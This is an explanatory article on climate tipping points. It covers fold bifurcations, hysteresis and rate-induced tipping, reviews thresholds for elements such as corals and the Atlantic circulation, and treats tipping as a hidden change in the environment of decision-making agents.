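# Climate Tipping Points as Abrupt Changes in the Environment of Decision-Making Agents

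## What is a tipping point, and what does it mean for an environment to be non-stationary?

A climate tipping point is a threshold in a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, a rainforest or an ocean current. A little more warming has only a small effect until the threshold is crossed. After that, feedbacks within that part of the system push it into a different state, and cooling the planet to its earlier temperature may not reverse the change. Climate scientists call a part of the climate system with such a threshold a tipping element.

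Such thresholds are worth studying for their physical consequences, from sea level to rainfall, and for their effect on decisions. Farmers, water authorities, governments and the computer programs that control equipment all act on rules worked out from experience. These rules depend on an action having much the same results next year as it had last year. Tipping can change those results, sometimes faster than anyone revises the rules. Explaining how requires some mathematics of thresholds and some theory of repeated choice.

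### Feedbacks and regimes

A feedback is a loop in which a change in a system acts back on itself. Damping feedbacks shrink the change. For example, a warmer planet radiates more heat to space, which cools it. Amplifying feedbacks enlarge the change, as when warming melts ice and the darker land and water underneath absorb more sunlight, which warms the planet further. Stocker, Belcher and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science for the Forthcoming IPCC Seventh Assessment*, attribute tipping to amplifying feedbacks, which they call self-reinforcing. But an amplifying feedback is not enough on its own, because if damping is stronger everywhere, the system has one resting state and returns to it after every disturbance. Two resting states can exist when amplification is stronger in the middle of the system's range and damping is stronger further out.

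One short equation has this property:

dx/dt = x − x³ + m

Here x is the state of the system, on a scale without units, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The term x is the amplifying feedback, and −x³ is the damping feedback. The control parameter m is a slowly changing outside condition, which might be warming or fresh water running into the ocean. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation, with random noise added, to describe how a tipping element evolves.

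The system is at rest where dx/dt is zero, which means m = x³ − x. When m is 0, the rest points are −1, 0 and +1. The slope of dx/dt, 1 − 3x², determines whether a small disturbance at each point dies out. At −1 and +1 the slope is −2, so disturbances shrink and the state is stable. At 0 the slope is +1, so disturbances grow. The system therefore has two regimes, meaning states that maintain themselves, separated by the unstable state at 0.

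Now let m rise slowly while the system sits in the lower regime.

| m | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −1.16 | none | none |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.40 | none | none | 1.16 |

The lower stable state and the unstable state approach each other until they merge and vanish at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577, where the slope of m = x³ − x is zero. The value of m there is 2√3/9, or about 0.385. Mathematicians call this event a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Only the upper state remains, at x ≈ 1.155, and the system has to go there.

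Returning the system to the lower regime requires lowering m well below the original threshold, an effect called hysteresis. Suppose someone lowers m to 0.30, a value at which the lower regime exists again. The system stays in the upper regime, which is still stable, and remains there even at m = 0. It falls back only when m drops below −0.385, where the upper state disappears. Between −0.385 and +0.385, both regimes are stable, and the system's history determines which one it is in. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, point to savanna and forest as a possible natural case of several stable states under the same conditions.

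Hastings and colleagues also describe the fold as a landscape, with the system as a ball resting in one of two valleys. For the equation above, the height of the landscape is V = −x²/2 + x⁴/4 − mx. When m is 0, a ridge of height 0.25 separates the valleys. At m = 0.30 the ridge is only about 0.025 above the floor of the valley at lower x, and at m = 0.385 it disappears. Random weather can push the ball over a low ridge before m reaches this threshold. The ball can also end up on the wrong side of the ridge if the landscape moves too fast.

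Fang and colleagues also analyze a second model, of the planet's mean temperature, in which both feedbacks have a direct physical meaning. Heat loss grows with the fourth power of temperature and damps any change, while absorbed sunlight grows with the square of temperature and amplifies it. With the settings they use for slow tipping, the stable state starts at about 274 kelvin, just above freezing, and an unstable state lies at about 161 kelvin. The two states merge once the sunlight has dimmed by about 24%. Fang and colleagues dim it by 0.04% of its original strength each year, so the model reaches the threshold after roughly 600 years of smooth change.

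A system can pass a threshold well before it completes the transition. In the first equation, if x starts at −1 and m jumps from 0 to 0.40, the lower regime disappears, but x moves slowly through the region where it used to be and takes about 19 time units to reach +1. By comparison, a small disturbance at m = 0 loses nearly two thirds of its size in half a unit. Cutting m to 0.30 within the first 15 units returns x to the lower regime, because x has not yet passed the unstable state at −0.34. Hastings and colleagues likewise argue that fairly quick action could rescue an ecosystem that has in essence already tipped.

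Real tipping elements have many variables, and their thresholds need not be folds. The equation shows how tipping can work, but not where any actual threshold lies.

### Abrupt and irreversible are different things

The usual definition comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Annex I*, the glossary to the synthesis volume of its Sixth Assessment Report, uses the term for a threshold past which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Under this definition, the change can be abrupt, irreversible, both or neither.

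Climate scientists have disagreed about what to compare a change with when deciding whether it is abrupt. The Sixth Assessment Report compared the speed of a change with the typical speed of past changes in the same system. Its glossary defines abrupt climate change more concretely, as a large-scale change that takes a few decades or less, lasts at least a few decades and has substantial impacts. In November 2025, 73 scientists met in Paris to prepare for the next assessment and found the comparison with the past ambiguous, partly because data on the past may be missing. Their proceedings, which the IPCC (2026) released as supporting material, contain a proposal to call a change abrupt instead when the system's response speeds up out of proportion to the forcing, meaning the outside push on the system. Such a change could take days in one system and centuries in another.

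The proposal fits the fold well. The resting state moves by 0.42 as m rises from 0 to 0.385, then by 1.73 with a further small increase in m.

Without the amplifying term, a change can be abrupt but easy to reverse. In dx/dt = −x³ + m, the resting state is the cube root of m. If m goes from −0.001 to +0.001, the resting state goes from −0.1 to +0.1, a hundred times as far. If m goes back, x returns along the same path because there is only one regime. The loss of an ice sheet, by contrast, may take thousands of years and still be impossible to reverse over any period that matters to people now alive.

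Irreversibility also needs a timescale, as participants in the IPCC workshop pointed out. In the fold, the old regime returns if m falls below −0.385, so whether the change counts as irreversible depends on whether anyone can bring m down that far and how long this would take. The workshop's revised definition describes a tipping element as a component of the Earth system that, once it crosses a critical threshold, undergoes self-reinforcing changes that are abrupt, "not reversible on human timescales", or both. The participants left the definition of "human timescales" for later work. Stocker and colleagues, several of whom helped run the workshop, expect the search for agreed definitions to continue throughout the next assessment.

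Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on tipping in nature and society, treats self-perpetuation as a separate quality, meaning that the change continues even if the forcing stops, until the system reaches a new state. This seems the most useful of the three qualities for telling tipping apart from a merely steep response, since the fold has it and the cube-root system does not.

Fang and colleagues quote a formal definition by Lenton and co-workers, in which a tipping point is a value of the control parameter beyond which a small extra push makes a significant difference to the state within a set observation time. The result can depend heavily on that time. If the fold system starts at x = −1, then after 10 time units x is about −0.63 for m = 0.385 and −0.55 for m = 0.40, a difference that an observer with noisy instruments might well miss. After 20 units, x is about −0.60 for m = 0.385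 and just above +1 for m = 0.40.

### What an agent is, and what it means for the rules to hold still

An agent is anything that chooses actions by a rule. One example is a dam operator who decides at the start of each season how much water to release. The state is what the operator takes into account about the present situation, here the water level and the season. The action is the amount released. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as the value of the electricity and irrigation water minus any flood damage. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as releasing a certain amount if the reservoir is more than half full at the start of the wet season.

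These parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A good policy earns a high expected total of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. The operator can calculate the best policy if P and R are known, and otherwise has to learn from experience. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

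The dynamics are stationary when P and R stay the same over time. The weather can still vary. Suppose that a half-full reservoir, with a normal release, fills up by the end of the wet season with probability 0.8. It fills in some years and not in others, but the dynamics are stationary as long as the probability stays at 0.8. The dynamics can also be stationary when there are seasons, because the season is part of the state. If the same level, season and release lead to a full reservoir with probability 0.8 in one decade and 0.2 in another, the dynamics are non-stationary.

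Stationarity allows an agent to learn from the past. If the odds of the reservoir filling stay the same, sixty years of records are sixty draws from those odds, and more records give a better estimate. If the odds were instead 0.8 for the first fifty years and 0.2 for the last ten, the pooled record would show the reservoir filling in about 70% of years. That figure is somewhat too low for the earlier period and far too high for the present one.

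### The same river with and without its control parameter

Suppose the rainfall that feeds the dam depends on a tipping element that follows the fold equation. The refill probability is 0.8 in the lower regime, where the region is wet, and 0.2 in the upper regime, where it is dry. The variable m stands for warming and rises by a fixed amount each year.

Whether this environment is non-stationary depends on what the operator observes. Suppose the state includes the water level, the season, x and m, and the operator has the right equation. The environment is then stationary, because the same state and the same release always give the same odds for the next state. The jump at m = 0.385 follows from the equation, so the operator faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can plan for the dry regime while the river is still wet.

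If the operator cannot see x and m, only the water level and the season remain visible. The physics is the same, but to the operator the probability of a refill stays at 0.8 for decades and then drops to 0.2 with no visible cause, so the environment looks abruptly non-stationary. Decision theorists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, in which fixed rules operate on a full state but the agent sees only part of it. The agent's history becomes useful because five failed refills in a row are evidence of a changed regime, even though the current water level is not. A policy based only on the current level cannot use that evidence.

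On this account, much of what people call non-stationarity in a tipping climate is a hidden variable. Measuring the control parameter m and adding it to the state would reveal that variable, and global warming is among the better measured quantities in science. But the first operator also had a correct model, which past data may not supply. Suppose an operator has excellent records of m and x, all from years when m was close to 0. Over that range, the lower state moves by about half a unit for each unit of m, in nearly a straight line. Extending the line to m = 0.40 gives x = −0.8, but the true resting state is +1.16.

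Adding the date to the state also makes any environment formally stationary, because the odds for 2040, for example, are then fixed. This doesn't help a learner, because each date comes only once and experience of one is no guide to the next unless some model connects them. Including a control parameter m in the state helps little more if m only rises, because the agent meets each value once and has no experience of values beyond the threshold until it has crossed it. Whether the environment is stationary in principle therefore matters less than whether the agent has grounds, from physics or from the distant past, for a model that holds beyond the range of its own experience.

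### Drift, a single break and repeated breaks

Non-stationary environments differ in how their rules change, and this affects which records an agent should trust. Suppose the refill probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2. It might fall by 0.01 a year for sixty years. Under this gradual drift, last year's probability is always a good approximation to this year's. An agent that relies on recent records and slowly discards old ones will make estimates that lag only a little behind the true probability.

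The whole fall might instead come in a single year. All the records are equally good until the break, but then they all become misleading, and for a while there are hardly any new ones. The agent has to notice the break, which is hard because the weather is random. Even with a 0.8 chance of filling, the reservoir fails to fill one year in five.

The odds might also switch back and forth. In the fold equation, this happens if m swings beyond both thresholds, or if strong noise keeps pushing the system across the ridge, so that, as Hastings and colleagues note, each regime lasts only a finite time. Similarly, Fang and colleagues recall that ice cores and sediments record repeated rapid climate swings over the past ice ages, including the Younger Dryas, a return to cold conditions as the last ice age was ending. Old records become useful again whenever their regime returns, so an agent does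 better to sort them by regime than to discard them.

A system near a fold can combine the first two patterns. The lower state drifts as m rises, and half of its total drift occurs between m = 0.30 and 0.385, just before the break. Coping well with the drift does not, by itself, give an agent reason to expect the break. Hysteresis makes the break more serious because the agent cannot count on the old odds returning when the warming eases.

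Whether a change looks abrupt or gradual also depends on how often the agent acts and how far ahead it plans. A shift that takes fifty years is abrupt to a geologist, and may be fast compared with the forcing that causes it. A dam operator who revises the release rule every season would experience the same shift as gradual drift, while an engineer designing a dam to last a century would see it as an abrupt change in the middle of the dam's life.

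## Which parts of the climate can tip, at what warming, and how quickly?

Most current lists of parts of the climate that could tip derive from a 2008 review by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and co-workers. They looked for parts of the Earth system, at least about 1,000 km across, that human activity this century could push past a threshold. The change also had to alter how the planet works, affect the welfare of very many people or destroy something unique. Nine candidates made the shortlist: Arctic summer sea ice, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC, the currents that carry heat northward in the Atlantic), the El Niño cycle in the Pacific, the Indian monsoon, the West African monsoon with the vegetation of the Sahel, the Amazon rainforest and the northern conifer forests.

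In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) reassessed the candidates using fourteen more years of research. To qualify, a part of the climate had to undergo change that becomes self-perpetuating beyond a warming threshold and has substantial effects. Arctic summer sea ice did not qualify. It is shrinking fast, and the dark water it exposes amplifies the loss, but the loss would stop if the warming stopped. They call this a threshold-free feedback. They also removed El Niño and reclassified the Indian monsoon as uncertain. They added coral reefs, permafrost and mountain glaciers, among others, bringing the list to sixteen.

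The team did not require changes to be fast. It extended the 2008 review's time horizon from about 1,000 years to about 10,000 to include changes as slow as the loss of an ice sheet.

*Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) is a further update, with contributions from 160 authors. Its section on the physical science, *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025), rates confidence that each system can tip, not that it will. Confidence is high for coral reefs and for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, and medium for the AMOC. The section also concludes that permafrost and mountain glaciers tip region by region and have no single global threshold.

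The table covers eight elements, with thresholds in degrees of global warming above pre-industrial temperatures. The coral thresholds, the upper end of the Greenland range and the lower end of the Amazon range are revisions by Abrams and colleagues. The other thresholds and all the times come from Armstrong McKay and colleagues.

| Element and change | Central threshold (°C) | Range (°C) | Years to unfold (range) | Main effect on people |
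|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water corals, die-off | 1.2 | 1.0–1.5 | about 10 | Lost fisheries and coastal protection for hundreds of millions |
| Greenland ice sheet, collapse | 1.5 | 0.8–3.4 | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | About 7 m of sea level rise |
| Ice sheet of West Antarctica, collapse | 1.5 | 1.0–3.0 | 2,000 (500–13,000) | About 3–5 m of sea level rise |
| Permafrost, abrupt regional thaw | 1.5 | 1.0–2.3 | 200 (100–300) | Damaged buildings and roads; more greenhouse gas |
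| Labrador and Irminger Seas, end of deep mixing | 1.8 | 1.1–3.8 | 10 (5–50) | Regional cooling and more extreme weather in Europe |
| Mountain glaciers, loss | 2.0 | 1.5–3.0 | 200 (50–1,000) | Threatened water supplies for millions |
| Amazon rainforest, dieback | 3.5 | 1.5–6.0 | 100 (50–200) | Disrupted rainfall across South America |
| AMOC, collapse | 4.0 | 1.4–8.0 | 50 (15–300) | Severe cooling around the North Atlantic; weaker monsoons in Africa and Asia |

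The times these changes take differ by a factor of about a thousand, so crossing a threshold can matter much more in some cases than in others to someone making decisions now. Seven metres of sea level rise from Greenland over 10,000 years averages 0.7 mm a year, which a harbour engineer could almost ignore. But the ice melts faster the further the temperature exceeds the threshold, and if it melted in the minimum time of about 1,000 years, the average would be 7 mm a year. Abrams and colleagues report that mangroves and tidal wetlands can build up ground fast enough to keep pace with a rise of only 4 to 7 mm a year.

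If warming passes the threshold of a slow element, there is still some time to bring it back down before the element tips. In an explainer on the paper, Armstrong McKay (2022) writes that warming would have to stay above the ice sheets' thresholds for a few decades to trigger their collapse. Corals and the Labrador Sea could change within about a decade. Fast elements therefore limit how high temperature can safely peak, while slow ones limit how long it can stay high, according to Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, an online summary of the 2025 report.

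### Where the numbers come from

Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed more than 220 papers. For each element, they combined evidence from past climates, computer models and present observations, then used expert judgement to settle on a minimum, a central estimate and a maximum.

The evidence for Greenland's threshold is fairly good. As the ice sheet's surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. In three modelling studies, this process becomes self-sustaining at about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7°C of warming. A fourth model had no threshold for complete collapse, though some of its losses became irreversible at around 2 to 2.5°C. Traces of past climates suggest that the ice sheet collapsed during a long warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the world was perhaps 1.5 to 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The team estimated the threshold at 1.5°C, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C.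 Abrams and colleagues raised the upper end to 3.4°C after near-complete melting occurred in a newer model at 3.2 to 3.4°C.

The AMOC estimate is based on much less evidence. The circulation collapsed in three runs of one climate model, at 1.4 to 1.9°C, and in two runs of another, at 2.2 to 2.5°C. In the other models it declined gradually. The team's central estimate of 4°C is higher than any of these temperatures, presumably because most models showed no collapse. The team gave this estimate low confidence.

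Armstrong McKay calls a tipping point "possible" once warming passes the minimum estimate of its threshold and "likely" once it passes the central estimate. By this rule, five tipping points were possible at the 2022 warming level of 1.1 to 1.2°C, and four become likely at 1.5°C. These counts are better read as a summary of where expert estimates lie than as probabilities. "Likely" would mean a chance above one half only if the central estimate were the median of a probability distribution, and nobody has derived such a distribution for most tipping elements.

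More research has not always narrowed the estimates. The range for West Antarctica moved down from 3.5–5.5°C in the 2008 review to 1–3°C in 2022, as evidence accumulated that its glaciers rest on ground that deepens inland. Retreat over such ground exposes thicker ice, which speeds up the flow into the sea. Abrams and colleagues now think even 1°C may be unsafe in the long term, and suggest a precautionary limit of 0.5°C. The range for the AMOC was also 3.5–5.5°C in 2008 but has since widened to 1.4–8°C, and the earlier precision was probably unjustified.

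The Amazon's warming threshold depends on how much forest remains, because the trees recycle about a third of the basin's rain and clearing some of them dries the rest. Abrams and colleagues cite modelling in which regional dieback begins at 3.7 to 4.0°C without deforestation, but at 1.5 to 1.9°C once people have cleared 22 to 28% of the forest. About 17% had already been lost by 2022. In the fold equation, the control parameter therefore combines warming and clearing.

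Models could supply firmer numbers if research groups tested them in the same way. Abrams and colleagues report that a search for abrupt shifts in the latest generation of climate models found sudden weakening in the ocean region that includes the Labrador Sea in 24 of 57 models, at a median warming of about 1.5°C. But a sudden shift may follow from a sudden change in forcing. To show that a model has tipped, researchers can hold the warming steady and see whether the change continues. When the 2022 paper appeared, Armstrong McKay called for deeper international analysis and pointed to a planned Tipping Points Model Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP), according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming*. In such a project, groups run the same experiments on different models, so that differences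 in the results come from the models rather than the set-up.

### Have warm-water corals already tipped?

The case that a threshold has been crossed is strongest for corals. When the water stays too warm, they bleach, meaning they expel the algae that feed them. They can recover if enough time passes before the next heatwave. If they die, seaweed may take over the reef and keep new corals from settling, even after the water cools.

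Lenton and colleagues state that coral reefs are crossing their thermal tipping point at the present warming of about 1.4°C. The central estimate of the threshold is 1.2°C (range 1 to 1.5°C), down from 1.5°C (range 1 to 2°C) in the 2022 paper. Between the start of the global bleaching event in 2023 and April 2025, 83.7% of the world's reef area experienced enough heat to cause bleaching, compared with 65.7% during the 2014–17 event.

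Warming had already passed 1.2°C when the previous report came out in 2023, but the announcement that warm-water coral reefs were crossing their tipping point came two years later. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) explain in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* that in 2023 they were not sure the upper limit of 1.5°C was so near. Warming then exceeded 1.5°C in 2024, and bleaching set records. They describe the decline as a process and say that not everything is lost, which is more cautious than the phrase "crossing a tipping point" suggests.

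Abrams and colleagues discuss reasons for doubt raised by researchers outside the coral chapter. Klein and co-workers reviewed the methods behind coral projections in 2024. They found that most methods gave a single outcome without probabilities, and that scientists disproportionately cited the ones that predicted the greatest damage. These tend to be simple models in which corals die once accumulated heat passes a fixed limit, although a limit that holds worldwide is difficult to establish. In laboratory work from the same year, Jury and Toonen found that many Indo-Pacific corals pass on enough heat tolerance to their offspring to adapt to roughly the warming the Paris Agreement allows. Abrams and colleagues reply that laboratory corals do not face overfishing and pollution, and that nobody has confirmed the result on reefs.

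The heat figures also measure how much reef was exposed to heat rather than how much coral died. Final mortality from the latest event was still unknown in late 2025. Between 2009 and 2018, a period with two global bleaching events, the world lost about 14% of its coral. Severe and worsening decline is well established, but the claim that most reefs have passed a point of no return is a plausible prediction about what will happen if temperatures stay at their current level.

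Climate scientists usually measure warming levels as averages over about twenty years, to remove temporary swings. The year 2024 as a whole exceeded 1.5°C, partly because a strong El Niño added heat, but McField and colleagues put long-term warming at about 1.35°C in 2025. A single month at 2°C in a climate that otherwise averaged 1.4°C would raise a twenty-year average by 0.6/240, or 0.0025°C. Most of the thresholds in the table refer to sustained warming, so a month above one of them does not mean that an ice sheet has tipped. Corals are a partial exception, because one hot season can kill a reef that is already under stress.

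### When one element pushes another

The fold equation extends easily to two elements. Let x be the state of the first, as before, and let y be the state of a second element with its own control parameter n:

dy/dt = y − y³ + n + d(x + 1)

The last term is the first element's influence on the second, and d is the strength of that influence. While x sits at −1, the term is zero, and y tips when n reaches 0.385. If d is 0.1 and the first element tips, x settles at about 1.155, the term becomes 0.216, and y tips once n exceeds 0.169. A second element with n at 0.2, about halfway to its original threshold, would tip because the first element did, which is called a tipping cascade. If d were −0.1, the same event would raise the second element's threshold from 0.385 to about 0.60.

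Whether real cascades are likely therefore depends on the signs and strengths of the links between tipping elements. Abrams and colleagues assessed 20 links and judged 15 to be destabilising, four stabilising and one unclear. Nine of the links involve the AMOC. Some pairs of elements have opposite effects on each other. For example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the AMOC, but a weaker AMOC brings less heat north, which cools Greenland and slows its melting.

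Fang and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which melting Arctic sea ice freshens the North Atlantic and weakens the AMOC, which reduces rain over South America. The Amazon then dies back and releases carbon, and the extra warming helps to destabilise West Antarctica. The reduction in rain looks doubtful for much of the forest, which makes the whole chain less reliable. Most of the recent studies that Abrams and colleagues cite find that a weaker AMOC would bring more rain to the southern and eastern Amazon, and less to the north. The extra rain would probably not make up for the drying that global warming causes in the south.

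There is little direct evidence for cascades. The 2023 report found few empirical cases, and the 2025 update added mostly model studies of single links. The count of 15 out of 20 also doesn't measure how strong the interactions are, so it cannot show how large their combined effect would be. Abrams and colleagues conclude that interactions add to the risk but that warming itself is the dominant factor, partly because interactions take time to unfold.

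The first elements to tip would also add little to global warming. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that losing the Greenland ice sheet would eventually add 0.13°C and losing West Antarctica's 0.05°C, spread over many centuries. Partial dieback of the Amazon would add about 0.1°C. Widespread permafrost collapse, with a threshold near 4°C, might add 0.2 to 0.4°C. Armstrong McKay infers that human emissions would still determine most future warming, and that passing a few thresholds would not set off a runaway process.

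### Can the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The AMOC has the kind of amplifying feedback that tipping requires. Warm, salty water flows north, loses heat to the air, becomes dense and sinks, which draws more salty water north. If warming or fresh water makes the surface water lighter, less of it sinks, less salt arrives, and the surface water becomes lighter still. A collapse would be among the most damaging events in the table. In models where the circulation has two stable states, its collapse cuts annual rainfall by 29% in the West African monsoon and 19% in the Indian monsoon.

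Model evidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation could collapse has grown. Abrams and colleagues report the first abrupt weakenings in full climate models without artificial fresh water or an extreme emissions scenario. But Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that winds over the Southern Ocean keep pulling deep water to the surface, so some overturning continues even under extreme forcing. Critics reply that those simulations were fairly short, and that the weak flow left at the end resembles what remains after a collapse in longer runs. Part of the disagreement is about how weak the circulation must be to count as collapsed.

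In June 2026, 61 experts on oceans, past climates and dynamical systems met to work out where they agreed about the AMOC. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* that the participants broadly agreed it will weaken as the planet warms, but not on how fast. The participants also agreed that about twenty years of direct measurement is too short a record to distinguish a human-caused decline from natural variation, and that statistical early warnings are not yet fit for use on the real ocean.

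Participants disagreed about whether the AMOC has already weakened since about 1850. The evidence for weakening is indirect, mainly a patch of the North Atlantic that has not warmed with the rest of the ocean. Some participants accept this patch as an indicator of the AMOC's strength, while others think that winds, clouds and air pollution make it hard to interpret. Abrams and colleagues cite published work on both sides, including estimates of a 15% decline over fifty years and a reconstruction from surface heat that shows no decline over sixty years.

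The participants also could not agree on whether the AMOC can tip under realistic human-caused forcing. They considered it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state, but disputed how likely warming is to move it from one to another. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cited repeated abrupt switches of the AMOC in the geological record as evidence that it can tip. The participants thought that its strength and structure had almost certainly changed during cold episodes such as the Younger Dryas, but found the evidence for total collapse in those episodes less robust than scientists had once believed.

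The other is freshwater hosing, a standard experiment in which modellers pour fresh water into the simulated North Atlantic until the circulation fails. They often add the water in unrealistic places and in amounts that are unrealistic given how fast Greenland can melt. Warming may also weaken the AMOC mainly through heat rather than fresh water, because warmer air takes less heat from the ocean and the surface water does not become dense enough to sink. The workshop report therefore recommends testing for multiple states with rising carbon dioxide, and describes hosing results as insufficient to determine whether the AMOC will collapse.

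These findings do not fit well with the headlines of the 2025 report. Lenton and colleagues describe the AMOC as at risk of collapse below 2°C, and the online summary by Global Tipping Points goes further, listing a tipping point as "likely" at around 2.0°C. In the same report's detailed assessment, Abrams and colleagues write that both the forcing needed and the distance to a tipping point remain uncertain. The detailed assessment is the better guide. A collapse that begins below 2°C is within the range of expert estimates, but no agreed evidence supports treating it as the central estimate. The workshop does not show that the AMOC is safe either, since its participants could not rule out tipping, and many climate models may overstate the circulation's stability.

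### Is "tipping point" the right term?

Some climate researchers think the tipping-point framing does harm. In *"Tipping points" confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), Robert Kopp and colleagues argue that the label oversimplifies processes that work very differently, and that distant, deeply uncertain thresholds convey urgency without giving people or governments a useful basis for action. They also worry that the public will confuse temperature targets, which governments negotiated, with physical properties of the climate. The table could cause this confusion, because three elements have central estimates of exactly 1.5°C, the more ambitious goal of the Paris Agreement. A reader could conclude that 1.4°C is safe and 1.6°C is too late, although the ranges for all three elements start at 1°C or below and end at 2.3°C or above.

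Armstrong McKay had conceded part of the criticism in 2022, when he complained that papers and news reports apply the term to arbitrary thresholds and to feedbacks that have no threshold. He proposed a stricter definition, which removed even a famous case, Arctic summer sea ice, from the list. On the charge of distraction, defenders of the term can point out that the 2025 report recommends faster cuts in emissions, as the critics do. Lenton and colleagues argue that waiting for certainty that a threshold has been crossed means acting too late, and the online summary presents the risk as rising with each 0.1°C. Neither argument shows that the term itself motivates people, which would have to be tested empirically.

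Some of the physics supports speaking of critical ranges instead of single thresholds. In an ocean model that Lohmann and co-workers used in 2024, slowly adding fresh water pushed the Atlantic circulation through a series of partly collapsed states, each with its own threshold, before any complete collapse.

But a range in the table can mean two things that call for different decisions. For corals, much of the range from 1 to 1.5°C reflects thousands of reefs with different limits, so losses mount steadily as the temperature rises. For the AMOC, the range from 1.4 to 8°C mostly reflects uncertainty about where one or a few thresholds lie. The AMOC could weaken only gradually through much of that range, and then a few more tenths of a degree could cause most of the damage. A government that expected the AMOC to behave like the reefs would wait to act until it saw partial losses that might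 never come.

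## Why can a fast change tip a system that would survive a slow one?

A threshold stated as a level of warming reliably predicts tipping only if conditions change slowly enough for the system to stay near its stable state. Under faster change, a system can tip at a temperature at which it still has a stable state. For example, an ocean current that is stable at 2°C could tip if warming reached 2°C too quickly. A system can also avoid tipping after the temperature passes its threshold, if the temperature falls back below it quickly enough.

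### Three routes to tipping

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) classifies tipping by its cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the stable state disappears, as the lower regime of the fold equation does at m = 0.385. Estimates of warming thresholds for tipping elements generally assume this kind of tipping.

In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push the system over the ridge while both regimes still exist. The time this takes rises very steeply with the height of the ridge. By the standard formula for escape over a barrier, noise that takes about 100 time units to tip the fold equation at m = 0.30 would take roughly 300 billion at m = 0. Weak noise therefore causes tipping mainly near a threshold.

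In rate-induced tipping, the stable state still exists but moves so fast that the system falls behind and ends up on the other side of the unstable state. In the landscape picture that Hastings and colleagues use, the whole landscape shifts sideways while the ball stays roughly where it was, so the ball ends up outside the valley even though the valley is as deep as before.

Ashwin and colleagues produced all three kinds of tipping in one simple model of the planet's energy balance by changing the model's settings. The causes can also combine. A system that lags behind its stable state is already part of the way to the ridge, so a smaller random push can tip it.

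### Tipping with no threshold to cross

One of their examples of rate-induced tipping has an exact solution:

dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

dL/dt = r

In this example m is a fixed positive number. The control parameter is L, which grows at the steady rate r.

When L is fixed, the system has a stable state at x = −L − √m and an unstable one at x = −L + √m. Raising L shifts both states by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 2√m. The system therefore has a stable state at every fixed value of L, and no value of L is a threshold.

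Now let L grow, and define y = x + L, which gives the system's position relative to the moving landscape. Its rate of change is dx/dt + dL/dt, so

dy/dt = y² − m + r

If r is less than m, this equation has a stable state at y = −√(m − r), and the system follows its moving stable state at a constant distance. If r is greater than m, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so y grows without limit and the system tips. This is an ordinary fold in y, with the rate r as the control parameter and m as the threshold.

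In the table, m = 1 and the system starts at rest. The last two columns give the point at which the system passes the unstable state, after which it would not return even if L stopped rising.

| Rate r | Outcome | Time to pass the unstable state | Rise in L by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Follows, 0.29 behind | never | – |
| 0.9 | Follows, 0.68 behind | never | – |
| 1.1 | Tips | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 2 | Tips | 1.6 | 3.1 |
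| 5 | Tips | 0.5 | 2.3 |

At a rate of 0.9, L can rise by 9,000 without tipping the system, but at 1.1 a rise of 9 is enough to tip it. A rate above the critical value tips the system only if it lasts long enough. At 1.1, the system still recovers if L stops rising within 8 time units. The faster L rises, the smaller the total rise needed to tip the system. The minimum is 2, the width of the gap, when L jumps suddenly.

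The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. If an earlier disturbance has left it at y = 0.5, the critical rate falls from 1 to 0.75. The critical rate is also easy to overestimate. Close to its stable state, the system recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 2√m. Assuming the same recovery rate all the way to the unstable state gives a critical rate of 4m, four times the true value, because recovery weakens with distance from the stable state.

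Slow systems are more vulnerable to this kind of tipping. If the system responds ten times more slowly, which means dividing the right-hand side of the first equation by ten, the critical rate falls to m/10.

### The Atlantic circulation at three speeds

The deep ocean responds slowly, which makes the AMOC a natural candidate for tipping under fast change. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) tested this possibility in the Community Earth System Model, which simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice together. They started from pre-industrial conditions and raised carbon dioxide to about four times its initial level at three speeds, measured in parts per million (ppm) a year.

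| Rise in carbon dioxide | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm a year | 1,750 years | AMOC stable up to +5.5°C |
| 2.5 ppm a year | 350 years | Collapse begins at +2.02°C |
| 5.0 ppm a year | 175 years | Collapse begins at +1.99°C |

The observed rise averaged 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025. As van Westen and colleagues note, researchers found a similar contrast in 1997 with a much simpler ocean model than the one used for the new result.

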